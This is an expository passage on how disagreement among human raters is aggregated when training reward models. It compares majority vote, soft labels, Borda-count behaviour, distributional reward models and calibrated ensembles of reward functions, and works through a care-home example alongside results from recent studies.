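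Group membership can matter more when a text is about the group. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, argue that members of a targeted group are usually well placed to judge whether a statement harms them, yet may be a small fraction of the raters. They trained a model to predict each rater's score for offensiveness from the text and the rater's background and opinions. Its average error in predicting the mean score of raters in the targeted group was 0.59 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.76 for a model given only the text. This shows that the group's judgments are partly predictable, but not how often a majority overrules them. Fleisig and colleagues accept that averaging works well where the truth is clear.

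Whom the developer hires also affects which groups are outvoted. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) learned rules that predict what each demographic group considers unsafe, and compared them with rules learned from majority labels. The rules for Gen Z, graduates, women and White raters were closer to the majority's. Each of these was the largest group in its category among the raters, so the result may reflect recruitment more than those groups' opinions.

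### Acceptable answers that lose the vote

Majority vote can also discard answers that most raters find acceptable. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians to judge chatbot answers to 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three participants saw each prompt with three answers, and marked each answer as acceptable or not. On 85 prompts (79%), two or more answers had majority support, meaning that at least two of the three participants accepted each one. Keeping only the most accepted answer on those prompts would discard at least one other with majority support.

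One prompt was about the use of Malay in a private company. All three participants accepted a pragmatic answer about corporate life, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and business practice. Their written reasons suggest they valued the second answer for its own merits.

Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The 79% figure therefore reflects a general willingness to accept answers, and cannot show that different answers appealed to different cultural perspectives. Chua and colleagues also report that one answer position won far more prompts than its total support would suggest. But 44 prompts had no unique winner, so the tie-breaking method may explain much of that lead.

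The study is also limited because twenty people are too few to represent Malaysia and the researchers did not train a reward model. A reward model scores every answer, so a runner-up can still get a high score if it beats other answers.

In the care-home example, all ten raters give answer C a 4, so all ten would presumably accept it. Four of them give answer A a 1. Majority vote still puts A first, because the raters only had to say which answer was better.

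### Confident models on contested items

A second 2026 study, *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* by Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, looked at what a model learns from majority labels. It used HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowd workers had labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on about half of the posts. In the test set, 42.6% of the disagreements were purely between "hate speech" and "offensive", somewhat more than the one third expected if disagreements fell evenly across the three pairs of labels.

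The researchers trained three classifiers on the same data. One learned from majority labels and one from soft labels, which keep each label's share of the votes. The third learned a separate output for each of 106 raters and averaged them at the end.

| Result on the test set | Majority labels | Soft labels | Separate raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where raters agreed | 80% | 80% | 83% |
| Accuracy where raters disagreed | 58% | 58% | 55% |
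| Average confidence when wrong on hate/offensive splits | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The model trained on majority labels was the most confident in its mistakes on these contested posts, as one would expect from training data that omits the raters' disagreement. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that none of the three methods solves the problem and that developers should change how they collect labels. They suggest a graded scale of harm instead of separate categories.

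The accuracy figures support that conclusion less well. Accuracy appears to be measured against the majority label, which a randomly chosen rater would match only 67% of the time on a post that splits two to one. Some loss of accuracy on split posts is therefore unavoidable, and representing the dissenters faithfully would not raise a model's score. The researchers also acknowledge that averaging the 106 outputs pools the raters again.

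The researchers tried to rule out careless reading by comparing the words raters had highlighted to justify their labels. In 58% of pairs of raters who chose different labels, at least half of the highlighted words overlapped. Many raters evidently reacted to the same words but judged them differently. With three raters per post, however, they could not tell a stable difference in standards from a personal quirk or a slip.

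Zhang and colleagues found something similar in reward models, which score chatbot answers rather than classify posts as the HateXplain models do. They trained one on pooled HelpSteer2 scores and tested it on 500 new pairs of answers. The average gap between the two answers' scores was 1.57 points where raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 where most of them saw a tie. Where raters strongly preferred opposite answers, the gap was 1.34, closer to the gap where raters agreed than to the gap for ties. The next section covers Ali and colleagues' comparison of five ways to handle disagreement in training.

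### What a panel of three cannot show

The Malaysian and HateXplain studies each had three judgments per item, too few to measure how divided people are on it. If 30% of the population holds a minority view, a random panel of three will include nobody who holds it 34% of the time. Even if the population is split exactly in half, one panel in four will be unanimous. A developer who keeps only unanimous items will therefore still have some contested ones, and their labels will show no disagreement.

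A two-to-one vote is just as hard to interpret. It could come from an evenly divided population or from one in which one rater in ten dissents. Larger panels would give a better estimate of the split, and asking the same raters again would show whether the dissenters hold to their judgments. A developer who pays for both and then keeps only the majority label discards most of the information collected.

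### When a system needs one answer

The best reply to these criticisms is that some decisions can't be split. If a user asks for help making a dangerous substance, the model has to help or refuse, and a policy that varied with the mix of raters' opinions would be easy to exploit. Even critics of pooling accept this. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, objects that if 60% of raters want direct answers and 40% want careful caveats, training will favour directness and serve the 40% badly, but would still keep universal safety constraints that no user's preferences can override.

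Other rules also produce a single answer, so the need for one does not by itself justify majority vote. Zhang and colleagues mention a policy of refusing whenever anyone thinks that complying is unsafe, which in effect gives each rater a veto. A veto leads to more needless refusals than a majority vote but misses fewer real dangers. Suppose five raters each independently mark a harmless request as unsafe 10% of the time. The model would learn to refuse 41% of harmless requests under a veto and fewer than 1% under a majority vote. Now suppose that only 30% of raters recognise a real danger, perhaps because the request uses a coded slur that others do not know. A majority vote of five raters would catch it 16% of the time, and a veto would catch it 83% of the time.

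A developer can avoid part of this trade-off by setting the policy before collecting labels. Coyne recommends separating the questions that raters answer and choosing a procedure for each. For example, a company might decide that its chatbot should not give verdicts on family decisions, then ask raters only whether an answer follows that policy. Most disagreements would then come from mistakes or unclear cases, and majority vote would handle the mistakes well.

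If the company instead wants the raters' own values to decide, it needs a reason why the outvoted raters should accept the result. One common defence of majority rule, which Coyne cites, is that people who lose one vote can win others. The four care-home raters lose on both pairs where they differ from the six. If they also lose every other vote on how frank a chatbot should be, that defence does not apply to them.

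## Training a single score on every rater's label

The simplest alternative to majority vote is to keep every label. In the care-home example, the developer trains the reward model on all thirty preference labels, including the four that put C (both sides) above A (the frank verdict) and the four that put B (declines to judge) above A. The Bradley–Terry formula and its loss stay the same.

The dissenting labels now limit how far apart the scores can move. On the pair A against C, six labels push A's score up relative to C's and four push it down. If this were the only pair, training would stop where the model gives A a 60% chance of winning, which puts A's score log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points, above C's.

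### Soft labels

A developer can get the same effect from one record per pair by storing the soft label, here 0.6 for A over C. The loss becomes

loss = 0.6 × (loss if A is preferred) + 0.4 × (loss if C is preferred)

which is the average of the ten separate losses. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses the same vote share as its training target, though its reward model also predicts a spread of scores. The two forms of training differ only when some pairs have more raters than others. Training on every label gives a pair with five raters more influence than a pair with three, while soft labels count each pair once unless the developer adds weights.

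A third method is to draw one rater's label for each item at random on every training pass. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove that this has the same expected loss as the soft label. They tested it on 10,000 small photographs that many people had sorted into ten categories. On a measure of how badly the model predicts the spread of people's answers, soft labels scored 0.510, random draws 0.505 and majority labels 0.728. When they kept each drawn label for 50 passes before replacing it, the score worsened from 0.503 to 0.669. If each item has only one rater, there is no other label to draw, so the labels represent the spread of opinion only on average over many similar items.

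*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari et al., 2025) compared soft and majority labels on image, politeness and sentence-reasoning tasks. Soft labels brought the models' predictions 32% closer to the raters' distribution on average, and accuracy was as good or better on every dataset. The models were also more uncertain on items people disagreed on.

These results may not carry over to reward models. A classifier outputs a separate probability for each category of each item, so it can reproduce a 60–40 split on one photograph without changing its prediction for another. A reward model gives each answer a single score, which has to be used in every comparison involving that answer.

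Soft labels also require several raters per pair, which many datasets lack. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (*Beyond the Binary*, 2024) tried to make up for this by asking a language model for ten simulated judgments on each pair. They kept the human label but varied how far the preferred answer's score had to exceed the other's. The required lead was 1 point if the simulated judgments were unanimous, 0.2 if they split six to four and zero if they split evenly. On 106 test pairs with more than one good answer, the correlation between the model's predictions and estimated public preference rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On 44 pairs with one correct answer, the correlation barely changed.

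The test was small and compared the results with three people's guesses about how ten others would vote. The method still trains on one winner per pair. Requiring a smaller lead makes training push the two scores apart less strongly, but no label favors the losing response.

### The voting rule inside the formula

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, under certain conditions, a reward model that fits a single score to conflicting labels ranks answers in exactly the order given by the Borda count, a voting method. An answer's Borda score is its average chance of being preferred to the other answers when a random rater judges.

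The paper treats disagreement between raters as one case of "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include a rater's identity, mood and private reading of the instructions. The theorem covers all of these, so the formula pools raters' mistakes and their differences in values by the same rule.

The proof starts from the point where training stops. Suppose raters compare every pair of answers equally often. If the model raises one answer's score slightly, the loss on each of its pairs changes in proportion to

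predicted share preferring the answer − actual share preferring it

When the total loss is at its minimum, its slope with respect to an answer's score is zero. The model may overestimate the answer's support in one pair and underestimate it in another, but these errors must add up to zero. The answer's average predicted chance of winning therefore equals its average actual chance, which is its Borda score.

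Halpern and colleagues give a short argument for the remaining step, that a higher Borda score means a higher fitted score. An answer with score t has an average predicted chance of beating an answer drawn at random from the full set, where drawing the same answer counts as a tie. This average always rises with t and is calculated the same way for every answer, so an answer with a higher average chance of winning must also have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and note that Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it.

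### Borda scores for the care-home answers

The vote shares from the ten raters give these Borda scores:

| Answer | Share preferring it in each of its two pairs | Borda score |
|---|---|---|
| A: frank verdict | 0.6 against C, 0.6 against B | 0.6 |
| B: declines to judge | 0.4 against A, 0 against C | 0.2 |
| C: both sides | 0.4 against A, 1.0 against B | 0.7 |

The Borda count ranks C first, although majority vote chose A. It counts margins, so C's ten-to-nil win over B outweighs its narrow loss to A. Halpern and colleagues note that taking the majority vote before fitting the scores amounts to a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many pairwise votes they win.

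To find the scores themselves, set B's score to zero, since only differences matter. The condition from the proof gives one equation for A and one for C:

P(A over C) + P(A over B) = 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2

P(C over A) + P(C over B) = 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4

Each probability comes from the Bradley–Terry formula. Solving numerically gives about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for C. As a check, these scores predict 0.42 + 0.78 = 1.20 for A and 0.58 + 0.82 = 1.40 for C. The averages match the raters exactly, but the individual pairs do not:

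| Pair | Raters preferring the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against C | 60% | 42% |
| A against B | 60% | 78% |
| C against B | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts that most people prefer C to A, but six out of ten raters preferred A. More labels from the same population would not correct this, because no set of scores can fit all three pairs. To match the first two rows, A would need to score 0.41 points above both B and C. B and C would then have equal scores, and the model would predict an even split between them, even though all ten raters chose C.

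### What the minority gains and loses

The four dissenters benefit from this rule because their labels help move C into first place. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over those with deeper but narrower support. They also report the usual criticism that it can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

But the trained model contains no sign that the raters disagreed. Ten different raters might split five to five on A against C, seven to three on A against B, and nine to one on C against B. The Borda scores are again 0.6 for A, 0.7 for C and 0.2 for B, so training produces the same three scores. Only the first group has a majority for A over C, at six to four, but nobody could tell from the reward model which group had trained it.

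A small gap between two scores is also ambiguous. It may mean that everyone finds the two answers about equally good, or that half the raters strongly prefer one and half the other. Zhang and colleagues tested whether small gaps identify pairs on which raters strongly preferred opposite answers. They trained Bradley–Terry models on majority labels and on all labels, then used the size of the gap to pick out these pairs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models trained on all labels scored 0.44 on MultiPref and 0.49 on HelpSteer2, and those trained on majority labels scored 0.46 and 0.48.

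Keeping all the labels made the MultiPref model less confident on every kind of pair, but the model did not learn where people disagree. On pairs where raters agreed, the average probability it gave to its favoured answer fell from 0.79 to 0.67. On pairs that most raters had called ties, it fell from 0.66 to 0.58.

The formula also doesn't account for the strength of each rater's preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises school pupils on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, while the poorer minority badly need the information. Because every label counts the same, the reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that omit the grant. A model trained to predict numerical ratings would converge on the average rating, where a strong minority preference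 can outweigh a weak majority one. In the care-home example, both methods give the same order, since the average ratings are 4.0 for C, 3.4 for A and 2.4 for B.

### The conditions behind the theorem

Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that raters compare pairs drawn uniformly at random, that the data are unlimited, and that the model can assign any score to any answer. Social-choice papers from 2026 examine what happens when these conditions fail.

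The ranking depends on which answers the developer samples, even when the ten raters' opinions stay the same. If the policy had never produced answer B, the only comparison would be A against C, and A would win it. More generally, suppose the developer draws the answers for comparison at random from the policy. C does 0.4 better than A when compared with B and 0.1 worse than A when compared with anything else, so C comes first only if more than one in five of the sampled answers resemble B.

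Such shifts are likely because language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and colleagues that gives an answer less weight if the sample contains many similar ones. The developer must choose how to measure similarity, and that choice also affects the ranking.

The scores also depend on how often raters see each pair. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when no scores fit the data exactly, Bradley–Terry training finds the closest fit, weighting the error on each pair by how often it appears. In the care-home example, A would overtake C if the pair A against C had more than twice as many labels as each of the other two pairs. A developer who collected extra labels on that pair because it was contested could unintentionally reverse the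 ranking, unless the training gave each pair equal weight.

Some pairs may have no labels. If raters had compared A with B and C with B, but never A with C, the scores would put C far ahead of A because every rater preferred C to B, and the labels would not show that six of the ten raters prefer A to C. Pukdee and colleagues find that the amount of data training needs depends on two things, how the comparisons link answers together and how decisive the preferences are.

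Real reward models cannot set each answer's score independently, because the same parameters produce all the scores. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Ge and colleagues that a model can therefore rank one answer below another even when every rater preferred the first. The proof covers models whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer. The weights that best fit the other comparisons can get the unanimous comparison wrong. Halpern and colleagues say later work extends the result to richer kinds of model. These results do not establish how common such failures are.

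A more flexible model does not solve the problem either. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. The first comes from features too coarse to tell answers apart, and it shrinks as the features become richer. The second comes from pooled preferences that no single score can fit, and it tends to grow with richer features because a model that distinguishes more answers must fit more conflicting comparisons. In experiments on simulated data and three real datasets, total error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

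Raters who know the rule can also exploit it. The six who prefer A actually rank the options A, C, B. If three of them falsely claim to prefer B to C, C's Borda score falls from 0.7 to 0.55 and A wins with 0.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive to misreport, which is well known in voting theory. Crowd workers paid by the task have little reason to misreport, but members of a public panel might do so if they know that their answers will shape a chatbot.

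### Five ways of handling disagreement

Ali and colleagues tested several pooling rules by training models on the pooled ratings. Each of their 1,095 raters judged five answers to prompts about gender. An uncensored open model had written most of the answers from a particular viewpoint, such as belief in patriarchy. Raters marked on a five-point scale how far they agreed that an answer was toxic, which produced 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 answers, about three per answer.

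The researchers turned the ratings into five training sets and used each to train seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change in score from the untrained models.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating, rounded to the nearest point | −0.229 |
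| Most common rating, with ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating, chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority vote did. For comparison, models trained on women's ratings were only 0.035 less toxic than models trained on men's. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority vote and consensus filtering suppress minority perspectives, but the results support the first conclusion better than the second.

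This experiment used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of better- and worse-rated answers without a separate reward model. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry loss, but it scores an answer by how much more likely the policy is to write it than the original model was. Dong and colleagues prove that their tradeoff also applies to DPO, so DPO and reward modeling share some problems. Still, the experiment does not show how a separate reward model would have scored contested answers.

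The training sets also differed in size. The full set had about three times as many ratings as the sets with one rating per answer. Raters disagreed on roughly 85% of answers, so the consensus set could have covered only about 260 of the 1,761 answers, and its poor result may simply reflect a lack of data. The supplement says that consensus leaves fewer examples but gives no count of training pairs for any of the five sets. A fair test of pooling rules would equalise the number of ratings, as Ali and colleagues did when they compared demographic groups.

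Ties also handicapped majority vote. When two raters disagree, or three pick three different points on the scale, no rating is the most common and the rule chooses one at random. With so few raters and so much disagreement, this must have happened often. That would explain why majority vote did hardly better than picking one rater, and it makes the 53% figure a weak guide to how majority vote would perform with larger panels or simple two-way choices.

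Using an AI judge adds some doubt. Two human experts checked 50 answers, and their agreement with GPT-4o-mini averaged 85% across toxicity and emotional awareness, which suggests the judge is generally accurate. But the raters often disagreed about what was toxic, so a single judge's score measures success by only one view of toxicity.

Lower toxicity is also a different goal from respect for minority views. A model that refused every request would score close to zero for toxicity but help hardly anyone. Some of the outvoted raters presumably thought an answer harmless when most called it toxic, and a less toxic model may suit them worse. To find out whether the minority fared better, the researchers would have had to compare the trained models' answers with what the dissenting raters wanted.

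The result for averaged ratings is the most informative. Averaging left one rating per answer, as majority vote did, yet it worked almost as well as the full data. The number of ratings therefore cannot explain why averaging did better than majority vote, though the number of training pairs may still have differed, because a pair needs two answers with different ratings. Suppose three raters give an answer 2, 2 and 5 for toxicity. The majority label is 2, which ignores the third rating. The average is 3, which reflects the third rating but is the same label as for an answer that all three rated 3. For reducing toxicity, it seems to have been enough that each rating could affect the label, even if the training data did not record the disagreement.

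## Training a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores

A single score for answer A, the frank verdict, cannot show whether all ten raters find it mediocre or six love it and four hate it. A distributional reward model instead outputs a spread of possible scores for each answer. In the care-home example, the raters' own scores have these spreads:

| Answer | Ratings | Mean | Standard deviation |
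|---|---|---|---|
| A: frank verdict | six 5s, four 1s | 3.4 | 1.96 |
| B: declines to judge | six 2s, four 3s | 2.4 | 0.49 |
| C: both sides | ten 4s | 4.0 | 0 |

The standard deviation measures how far ratings typically lie from their mean, and its square is the variance. Researchers have tried four main designs for predicting this spread, none of which requires records of which rater gave which label.

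| Design | Output for each answer | What the loss penalises | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance | A bell curve, described by two numbers | Giving the raters' choices a low probability | Winners of pairs, plus something to fix the scale |
| Categorical | A probability for each rating level | A mismatch with the raters' ratings or choices | Several ratings per answer, or winners of pairs |
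| Several reward functions | One score from each function | A gap between the functions' votes and the raters' votes | Soft labels from several raters per pair |
| Diffusion | A set of sampled scores, which can form several peaks | Errors in removing noise from a score | Ratings, or winners with invented scores |

### A mean and a variance for each answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 and called it distributional preference learning. Their simplest model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, which together describe a bell curve. The predicted vote is the chance that a score drawn from one answer's curve exceeds a score drawn from the other's:

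P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. As in Bradley–Terry training, the loss on a label is −log of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. Training requires only the winner of each pair. A wider curve brings the predicted vote closer to an even split, so the model can fit a divided vote without moving the means closer together.

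The same paper derives a measure, r², of the share of variation in scores that comes from the answers. It is the variance of the answers' mean scores divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance of scores within an answer. In the care-home example these variances are 0.44 and 1.36, so r² is 0.24, and about three quarters of the variation comes from who is judging.

The researchers tried this on a dataset in which raters had judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They didn't tell the model which criterion applied. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels had an r² of 0.89, one trained only on the harmlessness labels had 0.77, and one trained on both had 0.53. The predicted spread therefore grew when the labels conflicted, as it should. But this conflict came from two different sets of instructions, so it was probably easier to detect than disagreement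 between raters who follow the same ones.

A bell curve describes answer A badly. With a mean of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 1.96, the curve peaks at 3.4, where no rater stands. About 38% of it lies between 2 and 4, although nobody gave A a 2, 3 or 4, and another 32% lies outside the five-point scale altogether. The curve also gets the vote against C wrong:

P(A preferred to C) = Φ((3.4 − 4.0) / 1.96) = 0.38

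In fact, 60% of the raters prefer A. The four 1s pull A's mean below C's score of 4, and half of any bell curve lies below its mean, so most of A's curve lies below C's score. Training on the votes instead would fit them by pushing A's mean above C's, but this would misstate the average rating.

### A probability for each rating level

A categorical model assigns a probability to each level of a rating scale, so its predicted distribution can have two peaks. For answer A, it can put 60% on 5 and 40% on 1, matching the six raters who gave A a 5 and the four who gave it a 1. It also predicts all three votes correctly. A beats C whenever A scores 5, which is 60% of the time. A beats B equally often, and C always beats B.

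If several people have rated each answer, the developer can train the model on the share of raters who chose each level. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which ignores the order of the levels. Suppose 60% of raters gave answer A a 5 and 40% gave it a 1, and the model gets the 60% right but puts the other 40% at 2. Cross-entropy penalizes this error as much as putting them at 4. *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward Modelling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces cross-entropy with optimal transport, the smallest total distance that probability has to move to turn the prediction into the actual distribution. The loss is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for the prediction of 2 and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for the prediction of 4.

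The distances between levels must reflect what the levels mean. Li and colleagues used six levels that combined helpfulness with harmlessness, and measured distance by the difference in reward between levels. They gave a reward of −1 both to unhelpful but harmless answers and to helpful but harmful ones, so their loss does not distinguish between these two judgments. They also lacked ratings from a real crowd, and had a commercial language model play various personas instead.

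A categorical model can also learn from the winners of pairs alone. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses ratings from 1 to 9 and this loss, where the sum runs over the nine ratings i:

loss = −log Σ P(winner's rating is i) × P(loser's rating is below i)

The reward model takes the nine probabilities from the language model's predictions for the digits 1 to 9, so it needs no new output layer. The same 32-billion-parameter model scored 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points lower on benchmarks when trained with the Bradley–Terry loss.

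The paper argues that such a distribution can capture disagreement between raters, but its main experiments don't measure this. The researchers trained the model on about 130,000 pairs of answers with one winner each, then tested how often it picked the designated winner and how well its confidence matched labels of "bad", "normal" and "good". The loss always falls when the winner's probability moves to higher ratings and the loser's to lower ones, so only conflicting labels on similar pairs can keep an answer's distribution wide.

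When each item has only one label, a wide predicted distribution may just mean that the model is unsure. *Z-Reward* (2026), which scores generated images, usually has one human score per image, so it treats the distribution as the model's uncertainty over neighbouring scores rather than as the spread of raters' opinions.

### Why pairwise labels do not determine the spread

A vote between two answers shows which one each rater scored higher, but not by how much. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that a mean-and-variance model predicts the same votes if the developer adds a constant to every mean, or multiplies every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number. For example, answer A's mean could change from 3.4 to 34 and its standard deviation from 1.96 to 19.6 without affecting the predicted votes, as long as the numbers for B and C also grew tenfold.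 Adding a constant is harmless, as it is for Bradley–Terry scores. Multiplying is a bigger problem because it means a standard deviation of 1.96 has no absolute meaning.

Choosing a scale by convention may not be enough to determine the score distributions. The care-home example has six unknowns, three means and three standard deviations. Fixing the level and the scale leaves four, but the thirty labels provide only three vote shares. Categorical models have a similar problem, because votes depend only on the order of the scores. On a nine-point scale, moving A's upper peak from 5 to 9 would not change any votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that no method using only comparisons can always rank answers by their average value to raters, even with unlimited data.

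A real reward model learns from thousands of prompts at once, which adds constraints, but the problem seems to persist. In the anchor paper, an ordinary mean-and-variance model trained on HelpSteer2 predicted means and standard deviations that were strongly correlated, so the predicted standard deviation may have added little information beyond the mean.

Their remedy is to add labels about single answers, called anchors. Each anchor label records whether an answer's quality exceeds a low threshold t1 and a higher threshold t2, which amounts to calling it bad, normal or good. Let z1 be the value for which Φ(z1) equals the share of judgments above t1, and let z2 be the same for t2. Then

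σ = (t2 − t1) / (z1 − z2)

μ = t1 + σ × z1

Suppose the thresholds are 2 and 4, with 84% of judgments putting an answer above 2 and 50% putting it above 4. Then z1 = 1 and z2 = 0, so σ = 2 and μ = 4. The training loss is the usual loss on soft labels plus a weighted loss on the anchor labels.

This solution works only if the scores follow a bell curve. For answer A, 60% of the raters gave a score above 2, and the same 60% gave a score above 4. So z1 equals z2, and no finite standard deviation fits.

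The anchors in the experiments also came from models, not raters. The researchers used an existing reward model or two DeepSeek models acting as judges, and each source gave an answer a single score, which contains no information about how much people's ratings vary. These anchors can fix the scale, but the fitted variance may then partly reflect how hard the judge's score is to predict.

The table shows the accuracy of 3-billion-parameter reward models on RewardBench and on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. The anchors here came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

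| Training data and test | Bradley–Terry on soft labels | Mean and variance | Mean and variance with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, tested on RewardBench | 71.7% | 73.2% | 80.4% |
| MultiPref, tested on PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| HelpSteer3, tested on RewardBench | 79.4% | 78.7% | 83.8% |
| HelpSteer3, tested on PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% | 61.4% |

Anchors helped considerably on RewardBench but hardly at all on human preferences. Unlike the other models, the anchored models were also trained on a strong judge's opinions of individual answers, so this extra supervision may explain much of the gain. These benchmarks test whether a model picks the right winner with the right confidence, but not whether its variance matches the disagreement among raters.

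Labels that record the strength of a preference can also fix the scale of the scores. If the developer sets the score difference that "slightly better" stands for, multiplying every score by ten would change the predicted labels. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves a related result for training without a separate reward model. It shows that known margins for preference strength can recover both the scale and the differences in reward if the comparisons are connected in the right way, for example if the dataset compares A with B, B with C and A with C.

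### How well the models spot contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues built preference strength into a mean-and-variance model. A score difference below 0.5 is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant preference. The probability the model assigns to each range is the predicted share of raters who choose that label. The loss, KL divergence, measures how far the predicted shares are from the actual ones.

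They also allowed for the fact that a rater who likes one answer will tend to like a similar one. In their model, the difference between two scores has the variance

σA² + σB² − 2ρσAσB

where ρ is the share of raters who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1. A higher ρ makes the difference less variable. The model uses ρ only during training.

Assuming a bell curve makes the predictions inaccurate here, even if the model has the raters' actual means and standard deviations. For A against C, the model would predict 14% significant and 15% slight preferences for A, 19% ties, and 20% slight and 32% significant preferences for C. The raters' scores imply 60% slight preferences for A and 40% significant preferences for C.

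Zhang and colleagues trained their reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. They measured how often each model agreed with individual raters about which answer was better, and how well it identified contested pairs, where raters had significant preferences for opposite answers. On the second measure, guessing would again score 0.5. A mean-and-variance model marks a pair as contested if the two answers' mean scores are close relative to their spreads. The categorical model multiplies the probabilities of a 1 and a 5, which gives 0.24 for answer A, close to the maximum of 0.25, and zero for B and C.

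| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: spotting contested pairs | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: spotting contested pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry on majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Mean and variance, 2023 version | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance with ties and strengths | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Categorical, ratings 1 to 5 | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

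The new mean-and-variance model gained some ability to detect disagreement without losing accuracy. The categorical model was best at spotting contested pairs but slightly less accurate, and it needs a rating for each answer, which MultiPref lacks. The 2023 version learns only from which answer won and was not much better than chance on either measure, so the richer labels probably account for much of the improvement. Size did not help the ordinary models. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which has 70 billion parameters, scored only 0.400 at spotting contested pairs in MultiPref.

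A score of 0.615 is modest. For one contested and one uncontested pair picked at random, the model ranks the contested pair as more divisive 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If 11% of pairs are contested, as in MultiPref, and a developer sends the 10% that the model ranks as most divisive to extra raters, about one in five of those pairs would be contested, compared with one in nine in a random selection. More than 80% of the contested pairs would not be sent. These estimates assume that the model's scores for both kinds of pair follow bell curves of equal width.

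The distributional models do too poorly on this measure to guide decisions about single pairs, although Zhang and colleagues say they perform effectively. A weak signal can still help someone decide what to read first. Zhang and colleagues used the categorical model to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and read the 50 that it rated most divisive. In 21 of them, the answers differed over whether to comply or refuse, and another 8 were underspecified. They did not read a random 50 for comparison, so it is unclear how much the ranking helped.

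### Several reward functions that vote

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, keep single scores but train several reward functions. Each function scores every answer and so has a vote on every pair, and each vote has a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, on every pair, the functions that prefer an answer have a total weight equal to the share of raters who prefer it. Two functions are enough for the care-home example:

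| Weight | Ranking of the answers |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | A, C, B |
| 0.4 | C, B, A |

Together they give A 60% of the vote against each of the others, and C all of the vote against B.

The calibration error is the average squared difference between the functions' vote share and the raters'. Halpern and colleagues prove that, unless P equals NP, no efficient method can always find a perfectly calibrated set, even for a single prompt with known vote shares. But an approximately calibrated set can be small, because reducing the error to ε requires at most on the order of 1/ε functions, regardless of the number of raters.

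They also prove that a developer can remove extreme functions with little loss of calibration. A function counts as extreme if it often disagrees with a randomly chosen rater, so this method could remove the views of small minorities. Suppose only one of the ten raters ranked the answers C, B, A. The function representing that rater would disagree with a random rater nine times as often as the majority's function does, so the developer could end up removing it.

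Training adds one function at a time. The first learns to match the soft labels, using a squared-error loss. Each later one learns to match the remaining gap between the raters' vote and the current set's vote, and the program then recalculates all the weights.

The researchers trained eight functions from Llama-3-8B on each of four datasets. Two to four functions were often enough to get a lower error on new prompts than any single function could in theory, and the gains tapered off at around six. The functions also differed from each other. On MultiPref, the correlation between two functions' rankings of the same answers ranged from −0.33 to 0.69.

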